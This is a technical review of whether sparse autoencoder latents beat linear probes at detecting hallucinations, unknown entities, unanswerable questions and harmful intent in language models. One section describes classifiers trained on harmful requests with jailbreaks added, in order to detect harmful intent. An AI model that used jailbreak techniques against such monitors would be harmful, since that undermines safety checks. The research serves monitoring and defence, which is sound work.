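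A sixth dataset separates real news from fake news, but it is a poor test of truth. Every probe in the published results has an AUROC of 1.000 on it, and a single latent that responds to conspiracy theories and secretive organisations reaches 0.968. Scores this high suggest that probes can identify the fake articles by their subject matter or style.

Kantamneni and colleagues give exact scores for two of the five truth datasets, as part of an experiment with probes that use several tokens:

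| Dataset | Logistic regression, last token | Attention probe, all tokens | Best of six SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 0.885 | 0.903 | 0.854 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 0.695 | 0.697 | 0.708 |

The last column favors the SAE probes because it takes the highest of six test scores. Even so, they lose on PIQA, and their lead of about 0.01 on CommonsenseQA 2.0 is too small to mean much. Both datasets test common sense, whereas many hallucinations are errors about specific facts, such as a date or a name.

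### Why the first results looked better

The two lead researchers, Kantamneni and Engels (2024), had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion in a post originally titled *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, which covered just over 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, they won on more than 40% of the datasets, and with more noise, on more than 60%. Kantamneni and Engels recommended SAE probes as a useful addition to existing methods, and suggested that their resistance to label noise might help in studying truthfulness.

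They later added a notice to the post withdrawing the recommendation. Part of the problem was that the post relied on win counts. They noted in the post that SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses at small training sizes, so the probes could win a fair share of comparisons without any average gain. The post also used a single SAE, picked because it won most often on the test data. The toolbox test removes that advantage by basing the choice on validation data.

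In a follow-up post, Kantamneni and Engels write that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong enough baseline. Their clearest example is pooling. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. When they added a linear probe with attention pooling, the SAE probes' share dropped to 8.7%. The paper gives the number of datasets as 60, but these percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, the number of datasets in its results table.

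A positive result from Gallifant and colleagues (2025) has the same weakness. They reported that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets when they pooled latents over many tokens, converted each latent to on or off, and used the whole dictionary. Their baselines used a single token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the on-off conversion in their own pooling experiment and got worse results, although they kept only 128 latents.

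It is less clear why the advantage under label noise disappeared. The paper used a smaller dictionary than the post, a different number of latents and a different penalty on the weights, and any of these could matter. Logistic regression did better on average, but SAE probes still scored higher on many combinations of dataset and noise level.

On CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a single latent was less affected by wrong labels than trained probes were. The latent fires on ungrammatical text and reaches an AUROC of 0.76. Many of the sentences it seemed to misclassify looked mislabelled, so Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences. The majority vote differed from the original label for a quarter of them. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote more often than a 128-latent probe did, and logistic regression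 matched it least often. The latent could not fit the wrong labels because its direction was fixed before anyone looked at them.

However, all three classifiers were about equally accurate when scored against the vote on the whole test set. The latent must therefore have done worse on the undisputed sentences, which are the majority. Hallucination detectors face the same trade-off, since their labels often come from an automatic fact-checker that makes mistakes. A latent may be unaffected by some of those mistakes, but it also learns less from the correct labels.

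### When the test data change

SAE probes seemed to have the most to offer under distribution shift. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on eight tasks. They translated the test texts of three tasks into another language. In another three, they altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters. For the last two, which concern grammar and logical entailment, they used existing test sets designed to be unusually difficult. None of the eight tasks concerns truth. Heindrich and colleagues' tests on unanswerable questions are closer to hallucination. In those tests, the performance of single latents ranged from near chance to better than a linear probe.

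On the eight tasks, SAE probes often lost more accuracy than logistic regression, probably because they relied on confounds or because they used relevant latents that stopped working on the new texts. To test these explanations, Kantamneni and colleagues took three tasks on which SAE probes had transferred badly and selected the top eight latents for each. They had one language model describe each latent and another rank the descriptions by relevance to the task, then dropped the least relevant latents. This raised the AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but the third did better with all eight latents. The gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so confounds seem to explain only a small part of the problem.

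A task about the phrase "living room" illustrates the other explanation. One latent detects the phrase in English almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 on ordinary test data. When the texts are translated into French, its AUROC is 0.64, because it doesn't respond to the French phrase at all. The latent's description accurately mentions living rooms and parlours but doesn't indicate that the latent works only in English. The best of the eight latents on the French texts was the one ranked least relevant, described as responding to laboratory equipment. Kantamneni and colleagues did not find out why. Reviewing a short list of latents can therefore remove obvious confounds, but the descriptions don't reliably show which latents will transfer.

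### Detecting harmful intent

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran a more thorough transfer test on a single task. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in a user's request, a task that also doesn't involve judging truth. They chose it because it can be scored objectively, other people care about it, and they thought SAEs might have an advantage.

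The 4,046 training prompts combine harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with harmless ones from Alpaca. The team added a jailbreak, text meant to trick the model into complying, to some harmful requests. They also made some prompts harmless by adding an instruction, such as to count the words in the text, which keeps the alarming words but changes what the user wants. The 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts come from other datasets and use different jailbreaks and different harmless instructions, such as converting the text to capitals. A probe that relies on alarming words or familiar jailbreak wording should fail on these prompts.

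The probes use layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the out-of-distribution prompts. The best single latent did worse. Probes with 2 to 50 latents came close to perfect on the training distribution once they had about five, but they transferred less well than the linear probe, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted.

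They then considered whether the SAEs themselves were unsuitable. The public SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's replies. The team trained new SAEs on real conversations and also fine-tuned existing ones. Both approaches improved the probes, and the best single latent came close to the linear probe in some cases, but neither approach closed the gap. Adding the harmful prompts to the SAE's training data made no clear difference, so it seems unlikely that the gap came from a shortage of harmful requests in that data.

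Another experiment measured how much information the SAE loses. A linear probe on the full reconstruction ĥ generally performed slightly worse than one on the original activation h. The SAE therefore discards some information relevant to harmful intent, which accounts for part of the gap, but keeps most of it.

The comparison understates one benefit of SAEs, because Smith and colleagues had already used latents to clean the data. An early version of the probe relied on a latent for question marks. The team found that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and removed this and other formatting differences before the main experiments. Without this cleaning, the linear probe would presumably have learned the same shortcuts and transferred worse.

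An ordinary probe can sometimes reveal a shortcut too. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, which mixes human and AI-written text, a latent for full stops had an AUROC of 0.82 because AI texts more often ended with one. When run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, the logistic regression probe also responded most to punctuation. Kantamneni and Engels nevertheless found the SAE quicker to use, and they expect testing a probe this way to miss a shortcut that is only the second or third most important cue in a dataset.

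Sam Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, objected to treating these experiments as a test of SAEs, arguing that even a perfect dictionary might not produce sparse probes that transfer better. In Marks's view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. Smith and colleagues partly agree, and say they are now less certain that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe. A member of the team replied that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but that a clear gap suggests the SAE did not find the right concepts. The dispute matters little for choosing a detector, because the linear probe transferred better whatever the reason.

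Marks would accept a test in which a person chooses which latents a probe may use based on what the latents mean. The experiment in which a language model ranked the latents was similar, and it produced modest gains. But Marks is mainly interested in cases where nobody can collect labelled data that separate the intended concept from a confound, and the experiment did not address those cases.

Another response was that SAEs are meant for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. A linear probe needs labels, so it can only find a concept that someone has already named. The DeepMind researchers accept that discovery remains a promising use, but say they were testing the more ambitious hopes that SAEs would represent concepts cleanly and decompose activations completely. In hallucination detection, researchers already know what they want to predict. Discovery could still expose a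 confound in the training data or suggest why a model makes certain errors, but neither would necessarily raise the detector's score.

Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority, at least for a time. They based the decision on their probing results, other groups' negative results in steering models and removing unwanted knowledge, known flaws in SAEs, and a shortage of convincing successes. They say the probing results alone would not have justified it. They still recommend SAEs for exploring puzzling model behaviour and checking datasets. Several members of the team worked on a new collection of SAEs, Gemma Scope 2, which Google released later in 2025.

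### Sparse coding without an SAE encoder

These negative results might reflect the way SAEs compute their latents, and a better method could do more with the same idea. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, pursue this possibility with sparse coding, which is older than SAEs. Given an activation y and a dictionary W, sparse coding searches for the list of latent values h that minimises

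½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

As in SAE training, the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards sparsity. The FISTA algorithm solves this problem separately for each activation in many small steps, whereas an SAE encoder uses a single learned step.

The extra effort could help when familiar concepts appear in a new combination. Suppose a model represents three concepts in two dimensions, along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and a probe has to detect the first. In the training data, the first concept occurs only with the second, giving the activation (1, 1), and the third also occurs only with the second, giving (−1, 0). Logistic regression converges on the boundary halfway between these two points, where 2x + y = 0.5. At test time, the first and third concepts occur together and give (0, −1). This point falls on the wrong side of the boundary, so the probe misses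 the first concept. Sparse coding with non-negative values detects it, because the first and third are the only two of the three directions that add up to (0, −1).

In this example, a line can classify all three points correctly, but the training data give no reason to choose it. With many more concepts than dimensions, there may be no plane that classifies every point correctly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that if 100 out of a million concepts are active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions. The two estimates come from formulas that omit unknown constant factors, so they indicate a large difference but not exact requirements.

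In simulations with known concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on some combinations of concepts and tested them on others. Sparse coding with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. With a learned dictionary, it was more accurate than a linear probe (92% versus 83%) with up to 500 concepts, but less accurate with larger numbers. Classifiers on SAE latents had no consistent advantage over linear probes at any size.

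Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments suggest that such failures come mainly from the SAE's dictionary, although they blame the encoder in their introduction. When they kept an SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, recovery of the true concepts barely improved, because many of the dictionary's directions were wrong. Sparse coding also learned poor dictionaries at large sizes. With 5,000 concepts, its directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

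On real activations, the benefit over linear probes is very small. Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured it on eight tasks from SAEBench, a collection of SAE benchmarks. The tasks cover occupations in biographies, product reviews, programming languages, news topics and natural languages, and none involves judging whether a claim is true.

| Model | Sparse coding | TopK SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
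| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

Sparse coding beats the linear probe by 0.17 percentage points on both models. It beats the SAE on Gemma by more, about 1.2 points, so a different way of finding latents can help. But the test texts resemble the training texts, whereas sparse coding is predicted to have an advantage on new combinations of concepts. No public benchmark withholds combinations of concepts in natural text, so the evidence for sparse coding under distribution shift so far comes from simulations.

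### How much the scores reveal about an SAE

A sparse probing score might also be a poor measure of whether an SAE has learned meaningful concepts. To test this, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three versions of SAEs with restrictions on what they could learn. The first keeps the decoder directions at their random starting values, and the second does the same with the encoder directions. In the third, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. If sparse probing measures learned concepts, a normal SAE should score far higher than these.

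The restricted SAEs scored slightly lower than normal ones on the SAEBench probing tasks, averaging 0.69 against 0.72. The two were also close on automated ratings of how easily a person could interpret the latents (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 73,728 latents, and repeated them on a later layer and on Llama-3-8B.

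With tens of thousands of latents available, a classifier may find some that correlate with the label even if they don't correspond to recognizable concepts. Randomly chosen activation dimensions also worked fairly well in Lee and colleagues' hallucination probes.

However, the version with the 0.8 limit is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 0.02. Training can therefore turn these latents a long way towards real concepts. The versions with fully frozen directions are better evidence that learning adds little to the score.

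Korznikov and colleagues also measured how many features SAEs recover in a simulation with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and a TopK SAE recovered 43%. The reconstructions still explained about 71% of the variance, because the SAEs had learned the most frequent features. If real SAEs behave the same way, a rarely active concept could be missing from the dictionary even when the reconstruction is good.

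Since partly random SAEs get similar scores, a small gap between SAEs and linear probes is weak evidence that the latents are real concepts. Someone who only wants an accurate detector can still use the scores, because they measure accuracy directly. Other benchmarks have related problems. Delisle and Tan cite an audit by Chanin (2026), *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which found noisy evaluations and several metrics that do not track how well an SAE recovers known features.

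Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, identify another source of distortion. In many models, a few dimensions take extremely large values on certain tokens, often at the start of a text. As a result, a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the activation variance in the middle layers of the ten models they studied. An SAE can look accurate by reconstructing that direction and little else. On Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the dominant direction.

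Several latents can combine in many ways to form the dominant direction, so SAEs trained from different random starting points form it differently. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the model's predictions had no close match in a second SAE. Delisle and Tan reduced this mismatch by removing the dominant direction before the SAE and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

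The correction changed sparse probing accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model, averaged over four tasks (two on sentiment, one on news topics and one on emotions) with 20 latents per probe. Gemma 2 9B, the source of most of the negative results above, was the least affected of the ten models, and 92% of its top latents had a match without the correction. Massive activations are therefore unlikely to explain why SAE probes did worse than linear probes on that model.

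## Latents that fire on known and unknown entities

Language models often hallucinate when asked about a person, place or work they know nothing about. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) is the best-known case for SAEs in hallucination research. The paper reports that some SAE latents fire on names of entities the model can recall facts about, and others fire on names of entities it can't. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, one latent fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while another fires on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Both respond to the entity in the question, so they could be used to flag a hallucination before the model writes anything. The token-level probes of Obeso and colleagues, by contrast, score entities already in the answer.

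### Sorting entities by the model's own answers

Models differ in which entities they can answer questions about, so Ferrando and colleagues labelled entities using each model's own answers. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, along with attributes such as a film's director or a city's country. The model completed sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and a program compared the answers with the database, allowing for small differences in spelling. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

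They acknowledge that some labels will be wrong. A model can correctly guess attributes of an entity it knows nothing about, or know an entity well but get the attributes in the database wrong. Lucky guesses are also more likely for films, which have six attributes, than for players, who have three.

*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper that reuses these latents to make models forget facts, defines unknown entities more simply, as made-up names such as "Jaime Vasquez". No model can know facts about an invented person, so the labels are cleaner. But known and unknown entities are probably also easier to tell apart, since this approach leaves out obscure real people whom a model may half remember.

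### The separation score

For each entity, Ferrando and colleagues recorded every latent's value at the last token of the name. They then computed a separation score for each latent. For unknown entities, the score is

s = f(unknown) − f(known),

where f is the fraction of entities on which the latent is active. For known entities, the two terms swap places. A latent that fires on 60% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones has a score of 0.5 as a latent for unknown entities. The score ignores how strongly the latent fires. A detector that used only whether the latent was on or off would have an AUROC of (1 + s)/2, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to 0.75.

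A latent could score well on one type of entity for an irrelevant reason. For example, a latent for foreign place names might separate unknown cities from known ones. To avoid such latents, the researchers computed separate scores for players, films, cities and songs, and judged each latent by its lowest score. If one latent scores 0.8 on three types and 0.1 on the fourth, and another scores 0.4 on all four, the second ranks higher because its lowest score is 0.4 rather than 0.1. They searched every layer for the latent with the highest minimum score, once for known entities and once for unknown ones. They excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from a general collection of text, since these are unlikely to be specific to entities.

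In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores for all four entity types rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 and then level off. The highest minimum score also rises towards the middle layers, which suggests that early latents are more specialised and that latents for entities in general appear later. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B show similar patterns.

Because the researchers used all four types to select the latents, good scores on those types don't show that the latents would work on a fifth. They give examples of the latents' activations on companies, landmarks and invented fantasy names, but no error rates for them. They do report rates for a different test, on 283 song titles released after the models' knowledge cutoff:

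| Model | Unknown-entity latent fires | Known-entity latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The models should know almost nothing about these songs, although some titles may match those of older songs. The unknown-entity latents fire far more often than the known-entity latents, as the researchers expected. But in both Gemma models, the unknown-entity latents fail to fire on nearly half of the songs, so a system that relied on one of them to flag unfamiliar titles would miss many.

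### Familiar facts or predictable names

The latents might also respond to how predictable a name is. After "Michael", the token "Jordan" is easier to predict than a misspelling. Ferrando and colleagues tested this explanation on ordinary web text by correlating each latent's value at a token with the probability the model had assigned to it. The correlations were all below 0.07, and the researchers concluded that predictability alone could not explain the latents.

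This evidence is weaker than it looks for the known-entity latents in Gemma, because a latent that rarely fires will have a small correlation with token probability even if the two are closely related. The latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on only 0.6% of tokens. If we treat it as either on or off, its correlation of 0.067 means that the tokens it fires on are almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for Gemma 2 9B and less than 0.1 for Llama.

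The unknown-entity latents are harder to explain this way. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation is zero to three decimal places, although the researchers note that such latents tend to fire on tokens that are somewhat less predictable than average. A more direct test would compare known and unknown names that the model predicts equally well.

### Steering the model towards refusal

Developers train chat models to decline some questions when they lack the information, and Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the latents influence these refusals. They used steering, which adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction d to the activation:

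h ← h + αd.

They applied it at the last token of the entity and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's question. They had found the latents in the base model, which has no chat training, but ran this test on the chat version.

Steering with the unknown-entity latent made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It could also make the model refuse to say where LeBron James was born, a question it normally answers correctly. Steering with the known-entity latent slightly reduced refusals. In one example, Gemma declined to answer a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown without steering, but with steering it described a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength.

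The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, steering with the known-entity latent did not reduce refusals.

The steering was also very strong, with α between 400 and 550, which makes the added vector about twice as long as the activation. If the two are perpendicular, the edited activation has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the latent's direction and only 0.45 with the original activation. The results can be unstable. For example, when asked where a player called Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. At a strength of 200, it replied that it didn't have access to such information, but at 500, it started to describe him as a professional soccer player.

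A second intervention provides better evidence that the chat model normally uses the unknown-entity direction. The researchers changed every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along that direction, and refusals dropped sharply in Gemma 2 2B. This evidence is better because the change removes something the model already computes, whereas steering adds a large vector that might never occur in normal use.

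They also traced part of the mechanism to attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between tokens. Some heads in the later layers move facts about the entity from its last token to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. These heads attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced this attention in Gemma 2 2B, and steering with the known-entity latent increased it.

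The second effect is more consistent across models. The known-entity latent raised attention significantly more than each of ten random latents did in both Gemma models, and significantly more than seven of the ten did in Llama. The unknown-entity latent lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten random latents did in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. In that model, the second-best unknown-entity latent lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten did.

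Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model tends to decline to answer, and features for known entities suppress that response. They suggest that hallucinations often occur when this suppression goes wrong.

### Recognising an entity is different from answering correctly

A model can recognise an entity and still get a fact about it wrong. For example, a film counts as known if the model correctly names its director and one of its actors. The model may do this for *12 Angry Men* but give the running time as 106 minutes instead of 96, so the answer is false even though the known-entity latent is active. A model can also guess correctly about an entity it doesn't know. If a small town's name ends in "-sur-Loire", the model can guess that the town is in France even though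 it has never encountered the town and the unknown-entity latent fires.

The labelling method hides the second problem. The unknown set includes only entities for which every answer was wrong, so a correct guess about the town's country would remove the town from the set. A latent for unknown entities will therefore look better at detecting wrong answers on these data than it would in normal use, where some guesses are right.

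In an early abstract of *Do I Know This Entity?*, the researchers presented the latents as showing that models can have self-knowledge. In the final version, they wrote only that the results suggest models "might have self-knowledge", and that it may be specific to recalling facts. The cautious wording fits the evidence better because recognising a name is only one part of knowing whether an answer is right.

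### Latents for uncertainty

To predict wrong answers directly, Ferrando and colleagues looked for a separate set of latents in chat models. They kept only the questions that the model tried to answer and labelled each answer as correct or wrong. They measured the latents' values at a token in the marker that opens the model's turn. This token comes after the question and before the answer, so the model's activations at that point may combine information from the whole question.

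This search also takes into account how strongly a latent fires. For each latent, the researchers computed a t-statistic, the difference between its mean values on correct and wrong answers divided by the standard error of that difference. As before, they computed it separately for each entity type and ranked latents by their weakest result. They left out players because the model refused to answer almost all questions about them.

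The best latent in Gemma 2B, from layer 13 of 18, predicted errors on held-out questions with an AUROC of 0.732. Gemma 2B is an older model than Gemma 2 2B. On ordinary text, the latent activates where information is missing or undisclosed, such as in a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". The researchers found similar latents in Gemma 2 9B.

This result is closer to hallucination detection than the entity latents are, because the labels concern the answers themselves. But the score is modest, and the researchers did not train a linear probe on the same answers for comparison. They also report an F1 score of 72, which combines the share of errors a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers were wrong. If 56% were wrong, a detector that flagged every answer would get the same F1 score.

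Knowing what a latent represents could help a person understand why it fired, but a latent with a specific meaning could also cause false alarms. For example, a question about an unsolved crime may activate a latent for undisclosed information even when the model knows the correct answer. The tests used simple questions about films, cities and songs, so they don't show how often this would happen.

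### A replication with linear probes

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, a paper for an ICML workshop in 2026, repeated the search for entity latents on a much larger model and added the missing linear probes. The model was Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model with 27 billion parameters, and the SAE used the TopK rule. The signal was again strongest in the middle layers. The classifiers had to separate known from unknown entities across several types:

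| Classifier | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best single SAE latent, layer 31 | 0.814 | 0.731 to 0.898 |
| Logistic regression, layer 32 | 0.887 | 0.823 to 0.941 |
| Difference of means | 0.859 | – |

Both linear probes scored higher than the latent, but Vicentino describes the three as statistically indistinguishable and concludes that the SAE's contribution is interpretability. The intervals for the latent and logistic regression overlap, but that does not rule out a reliable difference between the two classifiers.

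A rough calculation shows why. The widths of the intervals imply standard errors of about 0.043 for the latent and 0.030 for logistic regression. If the two scores came from independent sets of entities, the standard error of their difference would be

√(0.043² + 0.030²) ≈ 0.052.

The observed difference of 0.073 would then be 1.4 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level, and its 95% interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.18. Even under this assumption, the result would not show that the methods are equally good, because logistic regression could still plausibly have a large advantage.

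If both classifiers score the same entities, their errors are probably correlated. A test set with many obscure but real names would tend to lower both scores, leaving the difference between them relatively stable. With a correlation of ρ between the two AUROCs, the standard error becomes

√(0.043² + 0.030² − 2ρ × 0.043 × 0.030).

The difference becomes significant once ρ exceeds about 0.52. At ρ = 0.7, it would be about 2.4 standard errors. A correlation that high is plausible, since the classifiers use activations from neighbouring layers of the same model.

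A paired bootstrap would show whether logistic regression's lead is statistically significant. It repeatedly draws a new sample of test entities, with replacement, computes both AUROCs on that sample and records the difference. The lead is significant if the middle 95% of the recorded differences excludes zero. The best latent should also be chosen on separate data, since choosing it on the test entities would inflate its score and understate the gap.

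### From detecting to controlling

Vicentino also tested whether the latents could make the model better at choosing when to refuse, so that it declines questions about unknown entities and answers those about known ones. This test is more demanding than the steering test on Gemma, because a vector that makes a model refuse every question would increase refusals on unknown entities without improving that choice.

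Steering with a single latent had no effect on calibration. Vicentino then removed 200 latents at once, about 0.3% of the dictionary. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations from that of removing random sets of 200 latents, so it was very unlikely to be due to chance. Al-Qurashi (2025) had earlier removed much larger sets, but the apparent effect disappeared when compared with a random control.

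The intervention made the model invent more answers, although its effect had looked like a success until Vicentino had Claude judge whether the answers were correct. On known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and correct answers fell from 8% to 0%. The remaining responses, which presumably include refusals, therefore fell from 30% to 23%.

The random control showed that these particular latents mattered, but not whether changing them helped. A latent can be useful for detection because it varies with the model's knowledge, even if the model uses it for something other than deciding whether to refuse. The attention results in Gemma suggest that some of the removed latents may help the model retrieve facts, in which case removing them could destroy correct answers without making the model more cautious. Vicentino's results don't test this explanation.

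Other evidence also suggests that a latent can predict errors without controlling them. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), an audit of latents in multiple-choice tests, found that stronger steering had a steadily larger effect in only 51.8% of cases for one group of selected latents, compared with 46.6% for random active ones. A developer who wants to use a latent to reduce hallucinations therefore has to measure correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, because measuring only refusals could hide the kind of damage that Vicentino found.

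Even before the intervention in Vicentino's experiment, only 8% of the responses about known entities were correct, and 62% were wrong. Some of that may reflect how the study defined "known" or how strictly Claude judged the answers. But if the figures are accurate, a detector that accepted every answer about a known entity would have accepted almost eight wrong answers for each correct one.

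## Recognising questions that cannot be answered

A model can know the subject of a question well and still lack the fact that the question asks for. For example, a user might supply a document about a company and ask who its finance director is, when the document never mentions one. If the model answers anyway, it has to invent a name or take one from memory, and the document supports neither. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) notes that models often answer such questions confidently. A detector that recognised such questions could flag them before the model wrote anything.

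Such a detector would catch only some hallucinations. Its labels describe the question rather than the model's response, so it would miss a wrong answer to an answerable question. It would also flag an unanswerable question that the model was about to decline correctly.

Heindrich and colleagues tested whether SAE latents transfer better than linear probes when detecting whether a question can be answered. Their new datasets differ more from the training data than those of Kantamneni and colleagues, who used translated texts and altered names.

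### Five kinds of unanswerable question

The training questions come from SQuAD, a standard set of questions about short passages. Two of the four transfer sets, IDK and BoolQ, already existed, and Heindrich and colleagues built the other two.

| Dataset | Test questions | Answerable example | Unanswerable example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 1,800 | A passage on England's first beer pump; when was John Lofting born? | A passage gives the year in which mergers of some German schools began; when was the last one? |
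| IDK | 484 | Singapore has reported 16 deaths; where are the deaths? | A text mentions a suspect's arrest; where was it? |
| BoolQ | 2,000 | A broadcaster renews *Grey's Anatomy* for a fifteenth season; is season 14 the last? | A passage about credit cards; are pasilla and poblano chiles the same? |
| Equations | 2,000 | n = 53, v = 90; what is n / v? | n = 17, u = 38; what is n * t? |
| Celebrities | 600 | A passage calls Gerard Butler a great actor; what is his age? | The same passage about "Tania Scott" |

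The celebrity names come from a list of the 1,000 most popular actors since 1990. For the unanswerable questions, the researchers combined common North American first names and surnames at random.

These datasets don't all define "answerable" the same way. A SQuAD question is answerable if the passage contains the answer, but neither celebrity passage gives anyone's age. A detector that perfectly identified whether the passage contains the answer would therefore classify every celebrity question as unanswerable and score 50% on a balanced test. BoolQ has the opposite problem, because a model may well know whether the two chiles are the same even though the passage is about credit cards. Heindrich and colleagues chose a broader concept, whether the model can answer the question at all, because it takes different forms in different settings. Poor transfer could mean that a detector learned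 a shortcut, or that it correctly learned SQuAD's narrower definition.

Some of the sets also allow their own shortcuts. A detector could solve the IDK pair just by checking whether the text names a place, and the equations by checking whether a letter has a value. A detector for unusual names might do fairly well on the celebrities.

### One latent out of 131,000

Heindrich and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2, with Lieberum and colleagues' SAEs for layers 20 and 31. Each SAE has about 131,000 latents. They ran 2,000 SQuAD questions through the model, half of them answerable, and recorded every latent's value at the last token of the prompt.

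They then scored each latent by five-fold cross-validation, fitting a slope and an intercept to four fifths of the questions, measuring accuracy on the remaining fifth, and repeating until every fifth had been tested. For the best latents, they fitted a final slope and intercept on SQuAD and applied them unchanged to the other datasets. They also trained the linear probes on SQuAD, using cross-validation to set the penalty on large weights. They did this ten times, on different random samples, to see how much the results varied.

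The main results use a latent's pre-activation, its value before JumpReLU. A detector built on one pre-activation is a linear probe whose direction comes from the SAE's encoder. When Heindrich and colleagues used the values after JumpReLU instead, they found fewer useful latents because many were inactive, but some still transferred well.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar data

On held-out SQuAD questions, the best latents at layer 31 were about 80% accurate and the linear probes about 90%. Theory predicts that the probes would do better. The transfer results are much less consistent.

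At layer 31, several latents and the linear probe did well on the equations. On IDK, a few of the top latents matched the probe. On the celebrities, a few latents did well and the probe did badly, which is the clearest case of SAE latents outperforming the probe. On BoolQ, the latents did badly.

Results at layer 20 were generally worse, and considerably worse on the equations. The celebrity set was the hardest at that layer for both kinds of detector, and only one latent scored above chance on it. Heindrich and colleagues suggest that separate latents may encode knowledge about celebrities, and that selecting latents on SQuAD missed them. The latents for known entities that Ferrando and colleagues found in other Gemma 2 models would fit that description.

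The cases where SAE latents beat the linear probe are hard to use in practice. Someone with only SQuAD labels would have to guess which of the top latents would work on new data, because SQuAD accuracy was a poor guide. At layer 31, the three latents that did best on SQuAD also transferred better than the others, but in the wider set of experiments this held only for the best one. Heindrich writes in *understanding sae features using sparse feature circuits*, a report to the project's funder, that no latent reliably beat the linear probe on all of the new datasets.

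The linear probe was not dependable either. Its accuracy on the new datasets varied strongly across the ten training samples, even though all ten came from SQuAD. In the harmful-intent experiment, by contrast, Smith and colleagues found linear probes nearly perfect on new data. A latent's direction is at least fixed before anyone collects labels, so a different sample can change which latent is selected but not what that latent responds to.

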